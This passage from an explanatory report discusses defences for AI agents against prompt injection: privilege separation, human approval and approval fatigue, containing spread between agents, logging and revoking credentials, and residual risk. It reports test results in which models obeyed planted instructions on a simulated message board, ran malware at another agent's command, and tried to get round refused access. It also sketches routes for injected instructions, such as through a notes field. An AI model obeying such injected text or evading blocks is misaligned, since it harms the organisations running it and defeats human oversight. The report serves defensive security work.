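| Untrustworthy input | It reads emails only from verified contractors | Take over a contractor's mailbox | Automatic handling of new contractors |
| Sensitive data | It can't query plant data | Create a false draft order | Drafts that include readings |
| Ability to change things | It only displays a suggestion, and the supervisor types the order | Mislead her with the suggestion | Much of the time saved |

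The rule applies to each session separately, so the utility could also split the job between two sessions. The first would read the email and fill in a form with fixed choices for the pump, the type of job and the date. The second would see the form but not the email, and could query the plant data. This would also satisfy David C's rule about lowering a model's privileges. But if the form had a free-text notes box, an attacker could use it to pass an instruction to the second session.

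Meta reports no tests of the rule and warns that agents that follow it can still fail. The rule also doesn't cover less serious outcomes, such as false information in an answer, though in a hospital that might be the most dangerous outcome.

### Human approval and its limits

Meta's rule, OpenAI's guide and the official advice for industrial plants all rely on a person approving important actions. This works only if the system requests approval at the right moments and the person notices when something is wrong.

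OpenAI has tested the first part. It placed models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases. In half of the tests, the models also received a policy telling them when to stop and ask the user. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the policy reduced the share of tasks with an unintended outcome from 18.8% to 8.0%. For GPT-6 Astra, the share fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and unintended disclosure of data didn't fall.

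The models made these mistakes with no attacker involved. An attacker could also inject an instruction to ignore the policy, so a company can't rely on the model to decide when to ask for approval. Separate software has to hold the action until someone approves it, as some of ServiceNow's settings do.

People also tire of approving things. Meta mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it, though it doesn't estimate how often this happens, and it notes that approval can be "disruptive or ineffective" for agents that run in the background. Suppose the supervisor at the water utility receives 40 drafts a day, or about 10,000 a year, and attackers cause five of those 10,000. She would approve about 2,000 genuine orders for every false one. Checking each draft properly might take two minutes, or 80 minutes a day, and she would soon be tempted to skim.

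The utility could ask her to approve only the orders that take equipment out of service. If there are two of these a day, she can review each one carefully. The other 38 would go through unchecked, and an attacker who knew the policy would target them. The policy is reasonable if an unchecked order can do nothing worse than waste a technician's morning.

The information shown to the approver also matters. OpenAI recommends showing the proposed effect, the system affected and the destination, since a familiar tool's name reveals little about what the tool is about to do. For example, a supervisor who sees "shut down pump 3 on Friday, requested by a new email address" has a reason to telephone the contractor that "create work order" would not give her. She would still need evidence from outside the assistant, because a model misled by a false email may also write a convincing explanation for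 the order.

### Containing an attack that spreads

There is less evidence for measures against spread. The most direct test, by OpenAI, examined whether a model obeys messages from unfamiliar agents. OpenAI gave each model a browsing task but no internet connection, in an environment where it could find a simulated message board. The board contained instructions encouraging improper acts, such as disclosing private information or approving access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. GPT-6 Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

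OpenAI revised this test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so the 52% figure doesn't indicate how often such behaviour would occur in normal use. The result for Astra is encouraging, but its task gave it no reason to trust the board, whereas agents in a company's own workflow have to act on one another's messages to do their work. In the experiments by Lupinacci and colleagues, a plain command from another agent was often enough to make a model run malware. In internal testing, OpenAI had noticed communication between agents working for the same user in the same software, but its evaluations don't cover it.

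Tests provide only indirect evidence that isolating groups of agents helps. Lee and Tiwari's self-copying attack succeeded about 20% less often when each agent saw only part of the message history. AppOmni's advice to split ServiceNow agents into small teams follows the same logic, but it is a recommendation, not a test result. Limiting how many others an assistant can message should also help, because an outbreak dies out once each infected assistant infects fewer than one other on average.

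Checking an agent's memory is also mostly a recommendation. OpenAI's guide advises companies to isolate and review what an agent stores, so that old text can't silently redirect sensitive actions. But a false note may look just like a true one. The medical defence that Sakib and colleagues tested faced a similar problem and rejected some good advice along with the bad.

To detect attacks, David C recommends logging the model's full input and output as well as its tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to get their wording right, so a series of failed calls may reveal them. OpenAI's guide advises more caution about keeping full text, because prompts can contain private information. A hospital would have to weigh patients' privacy against the risk that it may be unable to reconstruct an attack without the text.

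According to OpenAI's guide, an organisation that detects an attack has to both stop the agent and cancel its credentials. A credential the agent has already passed to another system still works after the agent stops, and cancelling it doesn't stop work already in progress. The Cline incident showed what can happen when one credential is left active. Some criminal campaigns now take less than six hours, so it makes sense to shut agents down automatically, but OpenAI would limit automatic responses to narrow actions that staff have approved in advance. Otherwise, an attacker might trigger the shutdown on purpose and leave a hospital without its assistant.

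A block must also hold when the agent looks for a way round it. In another OpenAI test, models ran into barriers such as a refused request for access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round them in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI considers most of these situations low-stakes and ran the test without its usual safeguards. Even so, the test suggests that software outside the model should enforce a shutdown, because a message telling the agent to stop may not be enough.

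### How much remaining risk is acceptable

Most developers no longer claim that they can eliminate prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. Developers argue instead that several imperfect layers of defence can make successful attacks acceptably rare. If an input filter and a check on actions each independently missed 5% of attacks, only 0.25% would get past both. Anthropic's browsing results suggest that layering defences can work well in practice.

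The strongest objection to layered defences is that the layers may fail together. A false statement that fits the agent's job could pass the filter because it contains no command, and the resulting action could then pass the check because it looks normal. An attacker who can email thousands of assistants will also find some victims even if most attempts fail.

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, regards prompt injection as a residual risk, one that remains after an organisation has done what it can. He says no product can remove it. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can use any tool the model can call, and to ask what the worst result would be. He fears a repeat of SQL injection, which peaked around 2010 after developers had put SQL databases behind many websites with little protection. Safer defaults became normal only after a decade of breaches.

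A flaw may become manageable without disappearing. In Anthropic's coding test, the attack success rate without safeguards fell from 7.03% for Opus 4.8 to 0.56% for Opus 5. Companies already use training, limits and monitoring to manage the risk of employees falling for phishing emails. The comparison is imperfect, though, because a trick that fools a model may work on every copy of it, while employees are often not fooled by a trick that worked on a colleague.

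David C also writes that if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". CISA similarly advises against letting language models make safety decisions in industrial plants.

The main argument against this view is that too much restriction can also do harm. The Record reports that one proposed safeguard would, as its proposer acknowledged, "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". OpenAI's guide warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push people towards tools with less oversight. A nurse who finds the hospital's assistant useless might paste a patient's notes into a public chatbot, which would be worse than using a moderately risky assistant that the hospital can monitor.

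That argument is persuasive for summaries, drafts and searches, where people will find another tool if the official one is too restricted. It is much weaker for valves and drug pumps. Conventional software already controls them, and nobody is likely to connect a public chatbot to one because the official assistant is slow. By David C's test, the water utility could reasonably let an assistant draft work orders if the utility could accept a false draft or a leak of the copied plant data. It should not give the same assistant a tool that changes pump settings, because none of the published tests shows a low enough failure rate.
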